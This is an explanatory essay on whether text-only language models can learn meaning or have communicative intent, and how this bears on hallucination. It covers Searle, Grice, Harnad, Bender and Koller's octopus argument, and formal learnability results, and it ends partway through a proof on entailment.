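# Text-only pretraining, intentionality and hallucination in language models

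## What do intentionality, communicative intent, grounding and hallucination mean?

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of data. Some of these models learn from text alone, with no pictures, sound or other sensor data. Some philosophers and linguists argue that such training cannot teach a model what speakers mean. Many of them hold that a text-only model therefore has no intention to communicate anything, and some add that this lack of intention is why language models state falsehoods so fluently. These are three separate claims, and each could be true without the others.

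In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author of their paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They asked for the day and month only if the model knew them. Over three attempts, the model output "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", and all three were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

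In the format the prompt asked for, "03-07" stands for the third of July, whoever or whatever writes it. This is its standing meaning, the meaning an expression keeps from one use to the next, and it is enough to make the answer false. Whether the model itself meant the third of July is a separate question, and so is whether anything inside the model was about Kalai.

### Being about something and intending something

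In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that Paris is crowded is about Paris, and a wish for chocolate is about chocolate. Intentionality is broader than intention, since intending to do something is just one of the mental states that have it, along with believing, hoping and hating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry, the term goes back to the Latin verb *tendere* and the image of a mind aimed at a target, like a bow. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, held that all mental states, and only mental states, have intentionality.

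So anything with intentions has intentionality, but a state inside a model might be about Kalai even if the model intends nothing by its answer. Brentano also noticed that a thought can be about something that does not exist, as when people admire Sherlock Holmes. A thought can also be about something without being true. Someone who wrongly believes that Kalai was born in July still has a belief about Kalai. A wrong answer is therefore not by itself a sign that intentionality is missing.

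Maps and sentences are also about things, which seems to be a problem for Brentano. The philosopher John Searle accounted for them by distinguishing the original intentionality of genuine mental states from the derived intentionality of written sentences, which comes from someone interpreting them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that computers, like sentences, have only derived intentionality. If someone types "2 plus 2 equals", the machine prints "4", but for Searle that "4" means four only to the people who wrote the program or read the screen.

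The argument for this is the Chinese Room. Searle, who reads no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching symbols to other symbols by shape alone. People outside pass in more Chinese, which they regard as questions about a story, and he follows the rules to pass back symbols they regard as answers. With good enough rules, the answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet Searle understands none of them. A computer running the same program has nothing that Searle lacks, so running a program cannot by itself produce understanding or original intentionality. One common reply is that the whole system of person, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered by imagining that he memorises the rules and works outdoors. He then contains the whole system and still doesn't understand Chinese.

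Not everyone accepts the distinction between original and derived intentionality. Daniel Dennett held that all intentionality is derived, including that of people, because we credit a system with beliefs when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Other critics argue that what a state is about depends on its causes and history. A photograph of Alan Turing is of Turing even if a viewer takes it for someone else, which suggests that its subject does not depend on interpretation. Fred Dretske added that a state needs the right history to have genuine content, and that learning can provide that history. On Searle's view, "03-07" was about Kalai's birthday only for its readers. On a causal view, it may have been about the birthday regardless of how anyone read it, depending on how the model came to have its internal states.

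### What a speaker means

The standard account of what a speaker means, as opposed to what the words mean, comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguished natural from non-natural meaning. Spots mean measles in the natural sense, so if the patient does not have measles, the spots did not mean measles. Three rings on a bus bell mean in the non-natural sense that the bus is full, and they still mean this when the conductor is wrong and the bus has room. Language has non-natural meaning, so a sentence that gives the wrong birthday can still be meaningful.

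To mean something by a noise or a mark, a person must intend to produce a belief in an audience, and must intend the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce it. The intention to produce a belief is not enough on its own. Suppose a man leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner. He intends the detective to form a belief, but he has not told the detective anything. Nor is it enough to intend that the audience notice the intention. If I show Mr X a photograph of his wife with another man, he may see what I intend, but the photograph would have convinced him even if I had left it in the room by accident. A drawing of the same scene would convince him only if he took me to be informing him and not just doodling.

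Grice concluded that a speaker who means something intends to produce an effect in an audience by means of the audience's recognising that very intention. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* spells this out, for a statement that *p*, as three linked intentions:

- that the audience come to believe *p*;
- that the audience recognise this intention;
- that the recognition be the audience's reason for believing *p*.

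Later writers called this whole set of intentions a communicative intention. That is the strict sense of communicative intent. In the looser sense, it is whatever a speaker is trying to get across or bring about by an utterance. Grice held that a sentence has its standing meaning because of what people generally intend to bring about by using it.

The birthday test is a hard case for Grice's original analysis. Kalai already knows the answer, so even a person who answered the question could hardly have been trying to make Kalai believe a date. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the same difficulty with a student who tells an examiner that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815. The student clearly communicates something, although the examiner already knew it. The encyclopedia also describes a station employee who reads out departure times without caring whether any passenger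 believes them. Anyone who says that a model lacks communicative intent therefore needs to specify which intention is missing, because people who mean what they say sometimes lack the one Grice originally described.

Grice's example of a traffic light comes closer to a machine's output. The change to red means that traffic must stop, but it would be odd to say that somebody meant this by that particular change. Grice thought the meaning still referred indirectly to somebody's intentions. A model's sentences might similarly have meaning because of how people use the words, even if nobody meant anything by them when the model produced them.

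The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller built intent into their definition of meaning in 2020. As Rhee (2026) restates their terms in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, form is any observable realisation of language, such as marks, pixels, bytes or movements of the speech organs, and meaning is the relation between form and something outside language, especially communicative intent. Under this definition, a model that has received only form has a problem from the start, because it has received only one side of the relation. Someone who uses "meaning" for standing meaning, or for reference, can reject that conclusion without disputing any facts about the model.

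### Grounding

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, rather than only to the people who read them. He gave the example of a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone would look up one string of unfamiliar characters and find only more of them, a "merry-go-round" that never reaches the meaning of any word. Harnad thought such a person might still learn the language, with difficulty, because people have deciphered ancient scripts with the help of a first language and experience of the world. Learning Chinese as a *first* language from the dictionary alone seemed impossible to him.

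The regress ends if some words get their meaning from something other than definitions. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how large that starting vocabulary has to be. A learner who knows enough of the defining words by other means can learn the rest from definitions. The paper describes those means as "almost certainly" the ability to pick out what the words refer to. The dictionary example therefore counts only against learning all words from definitions, and it leaves open how little contact with the world would be enough.

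Harnad was criticizing the symbolic AI of the time, which manipulated discrete symbols by explicit rules. Harnad proposed neural networks as part of the solution, because they could learn to connect names with sensory input. Today's language models are neural networks, but text-only models receive text instead of the sensory input Harnad wanted. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) therefore raise the problem again for systems that compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers. They also found that researchers use the word "grounding" for five different things. The table gives an example of each from their paper and shows what that kind of grounding would amount to in the birthday case.

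| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example | In the birthday case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and the thing it represents | the word "Paris" and the city | the name "Adam Tauman Kalai" and Kalai |
| Sensorimotor | a concept and representations from the senses or from movement | "football" and the sound of a kicked ball | the name and a memory of Kalai's face |
| Relational | a word and other words | "bachelor" and "unmarried" | "birthday" and "date of birth" |
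| Communicative | two speakers' understanding of what one of them has said | asking someone to repeat a garbled remark | asking which Adam Kalai the user has in mind |
| Epistemic | language and a store of knowledge | MYCIN, a medical program that searched a base of facts and rules to diagnose blood infections | a register of births |

Text provides relational grounding, and few people deny that models acquire a great deal of it. The philosophical dispute is mostly about referential grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that sensorimotor grounding does not settle this dispute, because it links one representation inside a system to another without explaining how either connects to the world. Rhee finds even the idea of referential grounding too simple if it suggests a link between one word and one object. Speakers use the whole conversation to distinguish Paris in France from Paris in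 Texas.

When engineers say that an answer is "grounded", they often mean epistemic grounding, for instance that the model drew on a document. The difference between this and referential grounding matters for hallucination. A register of births would have supplied Kalai's birthday, but the ability to refer to Kalai would not have. Kalai's colleagues can all refer to Kalai, and presumably many of them don't know the date.

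### How the models learn, and from what

Pretraining is the first stage of training. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. The model represents each token as a vector and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it computes, to make the token that did come next more probable in that context and the others less probable. After this is repeated over hundreds of billions of words or more, tokens that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. Training measures success only by how well the model predicts the text, so it treats a true sentence and a false one the same if they appear equally often in the same contexts.

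In post-training, developers train the model further on instructions, on people's preferences between answers, or on other rewards. Kalai and colleagues note that reducing hallucinations is often one of the aims. The phrase "trained only to predict text" therefore fairly describes a model fresh from pretraining, but not the chat assistants that most people use.

"Text-only" has also become a less accurate description of language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM were trained only on text, but multimodal models also learn from other data. One common method trains a model to tell matching pairs of images and captions from mismatched ones, which gives an image and a fitting caption similar vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière already counted GPT-4, released in 2023, among the models trained on images. The leading commercial families, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude,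 have accepted images since 2023 or 2024. However, DeepSeek-V3, which produced the three birthdays, is a text-only model.

### Hallucination

A hallucination, in this literature, is a plausible statement by a model that is false or that its input does not support. Plausibility is part of the definition, so a misspelt greeting is an error but not a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues follow earlier surveys in separating two kinds. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the user's prompt. Their example is asking how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The answer is one, and the prompt contains everything needed to find it. In ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 7. Extrinsic hallucinations contradict the training data or the outside world, as in the birthday example.

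"False" and "unsupported" mean different things. If a model summarises a report and adds a correct date that the report does not contain, the date is true but unsupported. A model can also repeat an error from its training data, which makes the statement false even though the data in a sense supports it. Studies that count hallucinations can therefore reach different totals from the same answers, depending on whether they check the answers against a document or against the facts.

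The definition doesn't refer to what the model intended. Hallucination therefore differs from lying, which requires an intention to deceive, and "models hallucinate because they lack communicative intent" is a claim about causes that needs its own evidence. There are rival explanations, including one from Kalai and colleagues that starts from how rarely some facts appear in the training data. The prompt in the birthday test also allowed abstention (declining to answer), so a model that didn't know a date didn't have to give a false one.

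The word "hallucination" has critics. It normally means seeing or hearing something that is not there, but a text-only model cannot see or hear. Kalai and colleagues themselves note that the error differs fundamentally from the human experience. Some writers prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for when certain patients with memory disorders fill a gap with an invented story, without meaning to deceive. This term fits the three birthdays better, but the patients believe their stories, and whether a language model believes anything is disputed.

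## Why would learning from text alone leave out what speakers mean?

The best-known argument that text-only training cannot teach meaning is in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020. Other researchers were saying that models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 "understand" or "comprehend" language. Bender and Koller thought this confused form with meaning, and concluded that a system trained on form alone has "a priori no way to learn meaning".

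### Expressions without their other halves

People talk for a purpose, such as to inform someone, to ask for something or simply to socialise. This is why Bender and Koller tie meaning to communicative intent. They write the relation as:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents. M is a set of pairs (e, i), where i is an intent that people can use the expression e to evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e.

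One expression can be paired with many intents. "It's cold in here" can be a request to close the window or a complaint to the landlord about the heating. In both cases its standing meaning is that the temperature is low where the speaker is. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs expressions with their standing meanings. Bender and Koller don't commit to a theory of what standing meanings are, requiring only that they have an interpretation, such as a way of checking a sentence for truth against a model of the world. They add that intents are not the same as truths, since speakers can be mistaken or lie.

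A speaker chooses an expression whose standing meaning suits what they intend to communicate and the situation. The listener recovers that standing meaning, then uses knowledge of the situation and the speaker to work out what the speaker intended. If a photographer asks someone "to do a Napoleon", the listener has to realise that this means posing with one hand inside the coat. Listeners can also infer more than the speaker meant. In an example from Bender (2026), *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, someone wondering whether to take an umbrella asks if it is raining. The other person says yes, then objects to the conclusion that this was advice to take the umbrella.

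With these definitions, the argument has four steps:

1. Meaning pairs expressions with something outside language, either intents (M) or standing meanings (C).
2. A language model learns only by predicting strings of text, so its training data contain expressions and nothing else.
3. Expressions alone don't carry enough signal for a learner to recover the other half of either kind of pair.
4. A language model can therefore learn neither M nor C.

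Including C makes this a strong claim. It implies that a model misses what A wanted from B on a particular occasion and also never learns that "coconut" stands for coconuts.

*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) describes the argument as making form-only systems fail to understand by definition. That is only partly right. The definitions settle what a model would have to learn, but not whether it could learn this from expressions. Step 3, which the thought experiments are meant to support, is a claim about learning and could be false.

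### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and gradually learns to predict how B will reply to A. O then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

Bender and Koller think O may well pass for B as long as A only wants to chat about the day. Small talk is mostly social, and the replies only need to be coherent. So they accept from the start that a system that hasn't learned meaning could be a fluent conversation partner.

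Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, and couldn't build the catapult even if it had the materials. But B often answered "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about mangoes and nails, and those words appear in similar contexts to "coconut" and "rope", so O sends the same reply. A may be perfectly satisfied. Bender and Koller argue that the reply seems meaningful only because A assumes it comes from a person who means something by it, and so finds a meaning for it.

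Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Praise would not help A, who needs advice that works with real sticks against a real bear. Bender and Koller say O would fail here. They tried the question on GPT-2, which output "You're not going to get away with this!" They also wrote a longer prompt in which a survivalist gives the advice. In one completion, the survivalist recommends punching the bear with a stick and then running to the store.

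Bender and Koller use the bear example to move from a point about definitions to a prediction about behaviour. They argue that a system could not learn from form alone to answer as well as a native speaker. Searle, by contrast, assumes that his Chinese Room does answer that well.

### Programs and photographs

To save A, O has to learn what the words mean and think of a good plan. Bender and Koller describe two narrower cases to separate these two tasks.

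In the first, someone trains a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but gives it no compiler and no examples of what any program outputs. The model then has to run a program and give the result. The meaning of a Java program can be treated as a function from its inputs to its outputs, so we can say what the model has missed without arguing about minds or intentions.

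In the second, a model trains on English text and a huge collection of unlabelled photographs, with nothing to connect the two. The test is a photograph with a question such as "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" The model has had some contact with the visible world and lacks only the links between pictures and words.

Bender and Koller admit that both tests are ridiculous and unfair. They say this is the point, because the tests are unfair in that the training data lack something that anyone who knew Java or English would have. Julian Michael's essay on the debate, *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), gives another reason such tests might be unfair, which is that they can require something other than what the model learned to do. A model that continues code might have learned a good deal about what the code does and still not print the result, because it was trained only to produce more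 code.

### How children learn

Bender and Koller argue that children don't learn a language just by hearing it. They are answering people who cite children's learning as a reason to think models could learn meaning from text. They cite an observation by Catherine Snow and colleagues that Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. They also cite Patricia Kuhl's experiments, in which infants who were learning English learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds from short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio.

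To learn a language, children seem to need joint attention, in which the child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know it. Dare Baldwin found that toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a word from someone who was attending to the object with them, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. In a study by Michael Tomasello and Michael Jeffrey Farrar, toddlers had larger vocabularies if their caregivers more often named what the child was already attending to. Adults can learn from books because people who already know a language can use it without joint attention, as Bender and Koller point out in slides for a 2020 talk that Bender reused in a course lecture, *Neural language models*.

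The evidence answers the claim about children well, but it is less convincing as support for Bender and Koller's further conclusion that we shouldn't expect machines to learn meaning from form either. The Dutch children had pictures as well as speech, so they lacked interaction, not sensory data. And Kuhl's infants failed to learn distinctions between sounds, which are form by Bender and Koller's own definition. Language models learn form extremely well without any interaction. If passive exposure teaches a model things that it doesn't teach a baby, we can't infer much about the model's limits from the baby's. In her 2026 lecture, Bender calls comparisons with children misleading because children learn in rich social settings. That seems right, but it applies to arguments from what children fail to learn as much as to arguments from what they do learn.

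### Objections, concessions and scope

Bender and Koller argue that the amount of text is irrelevant, since O, the octopus in their story, can listen for as long as he likes. He could not rely on memory alone, because people always have new things to say and he would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This rules out a learner that only memorises, but O also generalises by treating words from similar contexts as interchangeable. The dispute is about how much he can learn by generalising.

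Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, ask what would happen if O, the octopus, had also spent twenty years tapping a transatlantic internet cable. They agree that if he had heard only A and B, he couldn't respond sensibly outside the pair's usual topics. But they think that after reading the web he might have something "reasonably creative" to say about sticks and bears, even though he still couldn't recognise a bear.

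Bender and Koller accept that the vectors inside neural networks capture similarities in meaning, but they consider this only a weak reflection of meaning itself. O, the octopus in their thought experiment, can learn that "coconut" is similar to "mango" without learning what either word refers to.

Bender and Koller make a more important concession about data that represent intent. Much of the Java on GitHub comes with unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should output for a given input. For example, a test might specify that a function called "add" should return 5 when given 2 and 3. This is the kind of pair that is missing, according to step 3. Bender and Koller agree that a learner could conceivably work out the meaning of Java from such tests, and describe this as partial grounding, but they add that a human developer would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret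 the tests. They also welcome training on photographs paired with text, and on dialogues with a record of whether the communication succeeded.

The other limit on the argument comes from their definition of a language model as a system trained *only* on string prediction. They say explicitly that the argument doesn't apply to a system later trained on, for example, reading comprehension questions.

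This scope excludes most models people use today, because they have been post-trained and often trained on images too. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, takes the octopus to stand for models including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, but the chat versions of these models don't fit the 2020 definition. Even DeepSeek-V3, the text-only model in the birthday test, falls outside it because of its post-training.

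Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common form of post-training. As Bender (2026) describes it in *Artificial Intelligence*, workers or users evaluate a system's outputs, and developers use these evaluations to adjust the model further. A judgement that an answer was helpful resembles a record that a conversation went well, which Bender and Koller count as a signal about the apt use of language. The signal is thin, because it shows that someone preferred one answer to another but little about what anyone meant. But Bender and Koller never say how much signal would be enough, so their argument can't show that this is too little.

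Their argument still covers a model that has only been pretrained on text. But if that text includes unit tests, even this model has received some of the data they concede might help.

### Can a learner infer what the text leaves out?

A learner may still be able to infer speakers' intents from text, even though the text doesn't contain them. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, before anyone had identified the planet through a telescope. O is in a somewhat similar position, since Bender and Koller themselves say that whatever O learned reflects the intents of A and B.

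Still, the astronomers had a theory of gravity to work with. Bender and Koller claim that inferring intents is hopeless without some way of "hypothesizing and testing" them, and a tiny language shows why they might think so. Suppose its only words are "ka" and "mo", and its speakers use one to ask for water and the other to ask for food. A log of their messages looks the same whichever word means water. An eavesdropper who knows that these people ask for water more often than for food can infer that the more common word probably means water, but only because of knowledge from outside the log. An octopus with no concept of water or food can't do this. So the argument requires both that the data leave out intents and that nothing else available to the learner, including the patterns in a much richer language, could be used to infer them.

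Machine translation is a test of that assumption. Bender and Koller discuss systems, developed by Guillaume Lample and colleagues in 2018, that learned to translate between two languages using separate texts in each, without any translated sentences. The systems learned a relation between expressions in the two languages without seeing examples of matching pairs, presumably because words relate to each other in similar ways in different languages.

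I think this is a problem mainly for the photograph example, where the model also has both halves and lacks only the pairing.

 It is less of a problem for the octopus example, because O has only one of the halves.

Bender and Koller say that if form-only translation systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They resolve the contradiction by suggesting that accurate translation might not require understanding. Bender's 2026 article makes that harder to maintain. Her example is the sentence "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence". A translator into French has to choose a gendered pronoun for "they", and so has to know who feared violence. Bender writes that surface patterns can approximate this, but that in general it requires understanding the text and knowing about society. If so, a form-only system that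 translated such sentences reliably would be evidence against Bender and Koller's 2020 conclusion.

There is also some direct evidence that models pick up on intent. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) tested models on messages that ended in the same words but had different openings, which showed whether the writer wanted recognition or criticism. The models represented this difference more reliably than they acted on it.

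### Has the prediction held?

Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". In a test of simple arithmetic, they gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" five times. The continuations included seven, six, ten and five, but never eight. Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

The claim about arithmetic was wrong. Michael reports that in 2020 the blogger Gwern Branwen tried their prompts on GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text. GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, produced reasonable-sounding advice about the bear.

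Michael doesn't think the bear result matters much, because Branwen had to engineer the prompt carefully and roughly recalling official advice about bears is different from inventing a weapon in an emergency. But Michael also thinks GPT-2's failures were weak evidence that meaning was missing. A model trained on web text learns what people are likely to write, which is often not what is true or useful. "Pigs fly" may well be a more common phrase than "pigs walk". When the researcher Allyson Ettinger gave BERT the sentence "A robin is not a ___", its top suggestions were "robin" and "bird". That could be because BERT hadn't learned what "not" means, or because predicting a missing word is a different task from saying something true.

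The general prediction that a form-only system would eventually fail some test is harder to assess, because whenever a model passes one test, a defender can propose a more sensitive one. Bender and Koller seem to have put different weight on the prediction. In an online discussion that Michael quotes, Koller said that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" a learner that had only form. Bender said that the point was really to show what was missing from O's input, not to predict whether O could fool A.

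Today's chat assistants can discuss an unfamiliar catapult or suggest what to do with two sticks. Their success doesn't refute the prediction, which doesn't apply to them because they have had post-training and often training on images. A fair test would need a large recent model with text-only pretraining and no further training. Such a model would continue A's message instead of trying to help, unless the testers found a prompt that made a helpful answer the likely continuation.

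### From other people's intents to a model's own

Even if a text-only model can't learn what speakers intend, it might still have intentions of its own. A traveller who doesn't understand a word of the local language can still intend to ask for water. The octopus is also supposed to understand nothing A says, yet he is lonely and intends to pass himself off as B.

Sahlgren and Carlsson object to this part of the story because a creature that joins a conversation out of loneliness must already have some idea of what communication is. They say that if O is just a language model, he wouldn't reply spontaneously, since a language model produces output when prompted and the intent usually comes from the person using it. But they treat this as a point about agency rather than understanding. A simple scripted chatbot that books restaurant tables has a plan and can sort replies by intent. If handling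 intents were the measure of understanding, this chatbot would understand more than a language model that is nearly as good as people at reading comprehension, which they think is absurd.

So the claim that models lack communicative intent needs a separate argument. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) offers one, though the paper is mostly about the risks of ever-larger language models, including their environmental impact and the biases in their training data. It also introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that uses probabilities to stitch together forms from its training data, without reference to meaning.

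Bender, Gebru and colleagues write that a language model's text is "not grounded in communicative intent". They give two reasons: the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and the machine can't do so. The first reason concerns only one possible source of intention, the training data, and leaves open others, such as later training with rewards. The second reason nearly restates the conclusion.

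They also consider systems that steer a model towards a particular topic or style, and deny that this amounts to communicative intent. They suggest distinguishing the two by asking whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Accountability is a poor guide to intent, though it matters when a statement turns out to be false. A railway company can be accountable for an automatic departure board that has no intentions, and the writer of an anonymous letter may intend to communicate a great deal without being accountable to anyone.

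The paper is more persuasive about readers. People interpret a text by forming an idea of who wrote it and what that person meant, even when nobody wrote it. This can have serious consequences, as when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation conveyed a different intent from the one he had.

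Bender's position has changed little since. In the February 2026 lecture, Bender repeats that language models receive only form as input, and that the octopus learns only patterns in form. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender compares today's chatbots with ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by following simple rules, such as turning a user's statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked that people confided in it. Bender grants that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are more complex, but writes that they too are "only manipulating linguistic form" and that users are "imagining a mind that isn't there".

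People saw a mind in ELIZA, which had none, so the impression of a mind is poor evidence for one, but this doesn't show that the impression is always wrong. We know ELIZA had no mind from reading its rules. Bender's case against a mind in chatbots relies on the claim that they only manipulate form, and the 2020 argument for that claim covers only systems trained on string prediction. Bender's article describes how human evaluations shape chatbots after pretraining, but as an example of hidden labour, not as a possible source of the signal that the octopus lacked.

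## Can the meaning of a language be worked out from its strings?

Bender and Koller claimed that expressions alone carry too little signal for a learner to recover their meaning. For a simple enough language, one can try to prove or disprove this. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues did so in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), starting from the unit tests that Bender and Koller conceded might help a learner with Java. Programmers mostly write tests they expect to pass, so a learner that sees many lines like `x = 3; assert x == 3` might work out what `x = 3` does without ever running any code.

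### A learner that can ask questions

Merrill and colleagues give the learner an "assertion oracle" instead of a corpus. The learner submits two expressions and a context, which is the text to the left and right of them, and the oracle returns whether the two have the same value there. The learner can choose its own queries and make any finite number of them. A real corpus offers far less, so if a learner fails even with the oracle, assertions in ordinary text won't be enough either, although text might contain other kinds of clue.

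To succeed, the learner has to *emulate* the language, which takes two programs. The first, μ, can query the oracle and turns each expression into a representation. The second, δ, has no access to the oracle. It receives two representations and a context, and decides whether the expressions have the same value in that context. For all expressions e and e′, and every context κ in which both are valid, the two programs must satisfy:

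⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) = 1

Here ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of e in the context κ, and an output of 1 means "same value". A single wrong answer counts as failure.

In another way the standard is low, because the learner has to know that two expressions have the same value but not what that value is. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning is a link between words and real objects, a system with only text can't have it in any direct sense. They were testing the stronger claim that such a system can't even emulate understanding.

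### When an expression always means the same thing

Emulation is possible if every expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. Merrill and colleagues call such languages strongly transparent. One example is a language of sums, in which "2+6" has the value 8 wherever it appears.

The learner goes through all strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries whether each one has the same value as "2+6". The first match is "8", so the learner stores the position of "8" in the list. For "3+5" it also stops at "8" and stores the same position. To compare the two sums, δ only has to check whether the stored positions are equal. The search always ends because every expression matches itself. Because the values never change, a comparison made in one context holds in all of them.

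This proves that emulation is possible, though nobody would use it as a practical method. It shows that a learner with no concept of number could sort every sum correctly, using only answers about which strings go together.

### When meaning depends on context

For the opposite case, Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages from short Python programs like this one:

```
def leq():
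    return n < M
print(leq())
```

In each program, n is a number that the learner can see, such as 5 or 2000. M is fixed within a given language and may be infinite, but the learner doesn't know its value. For any n, the learner has to be able to tell whether `leq()` has the same value as `True`.

Suppose the learner queries this for n = 10, 100 and 1000, gets a yes each time, and stops. M could be infinite, in which case `leq()` is true in every program, or it could be 1001. The oracle would have given the same answers in both cases, so the learner would have stored the same representations, yet the correct answers differ at n = 2000. Whatever its strategy, the learner must stop querying at some point if M is infinite, and a finite M just above its largest query would have led to the same answers. So no learner can emulate every language in the family.

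The same argument applies if the values are speakers' intents rather than standing meanings. Merrill and colleagues note that even an oracle that revealed intents would not be enough.

The theorem is weaker evidence against learning meaning from text than it might seem, because it relies on an infinite range of possibilities and allows no errors. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about twenty queries for numbers up to a million. The failure also isn't specific to text-only learners. Someone who could run these programs in a Python interpreter, but couldn't look up M, would see the same outputs and be equally unable to rule out a False at some larger n. The learner lacks one fact about M, which general contact with the world wouldn't necessarily supply.

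### Do trained models manage it?

Real models can't query an oracle. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested whether ordinary training is enough. Wu, Merrill and colleagues trained two small models from scratch on a logical language whose expressions combine T (true) and F (false) using "and", "or" and "not". One model predicted the next token, like GPT-2, and the other filled in hidden tokens, like RoBERTa. The training text consisted of equations between expressions with the same truth value, such as (T and F) = (F or F). T and F never appeared alone on one side, so the text never directly stated an expression's value.

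Wu and colleagues then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to judge whether two unseen expressions had the same value. The probe was right 98.8% of the time on the GPT-2-style model and 50% of the time on an untrained model of the same design. They also tested the models without a probe, by comparing the probabilities the models assigned to T and F. The GPT-2-style model was right 97.0% of the time and the RoBERTa-style model 95.4%. Wu and colleagues present this as an answer to the claim that no pure language model can do simple arithmetic.

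The researchers next changed the rules so that "not T" could reverse the meaning of T elsewhere in the same expression. The probe's accuracy fell to 79.9% on the GPT-2-style model and to chance on the RoBERTa-style model. Context dependence made meaning harder to learn, but for the GPT-2-style model it was far from the complete barrier the theorem might suggest.

These successes depended on unusually tidy data. For every equation a = b, the training text also had to include a = a and b = b, the kind of statement people seldom write in ordinary language. Without them, accuracy stayed at about 50%. Adding the reversed equation b = a as well raised accuracy from 92.7% to 98.8%.

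Wu and colleagues also studied a kind of context dependence in English. Superman is Clark Kent, but "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false. They tested whether a probe on GPT-2 and BERT could detect when swapping a name for a description changes a sentence's meaning, as it does in "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space". The probe scored 50.4% and 51.0% after they added a second clause to keep it from simply relying on verbs like "wants".

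Little can be concluded from this failure, because a probe can miss something that a model has learned. In the logic language, the same type of probe scored 50.1% on the RoBERTa-style model, which got 95.4% when tested directly.

### What people leave unsaid

Ordinary prose contains few equations, but it has other patterns that depend on meaning. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, give the example of someone who says "I have two cats." The next sentence is unlikely to be "I don't have a cat", which contradicts the first, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing. "One is orange" is fine. If people avoid contradicting and repeating themselves, then the sentences that follow one another in a corpus carry traces of what entails what. (One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is.)

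Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, turned this into a proof. They began with unrealistic speakers who pick sentences at random from those they believe to be true. For these speakers, a sentence x entails a sentence y exactly when:

p(xy) = p(xx)

This means that after saying x, a speaker is as likely to say y as to repeat x. Let x be "John has at least two cats". Every speaker who says this also believes that John has at least one cat, so "John has at least one cat" is as likely to come next as a repetition of x. But only some of them believe that he has three cats, so "John has three cats" comes next less often.

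Real people try to be informative and brief, as Grice observed. For speakers who balance these two aims, the condition becomes:

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

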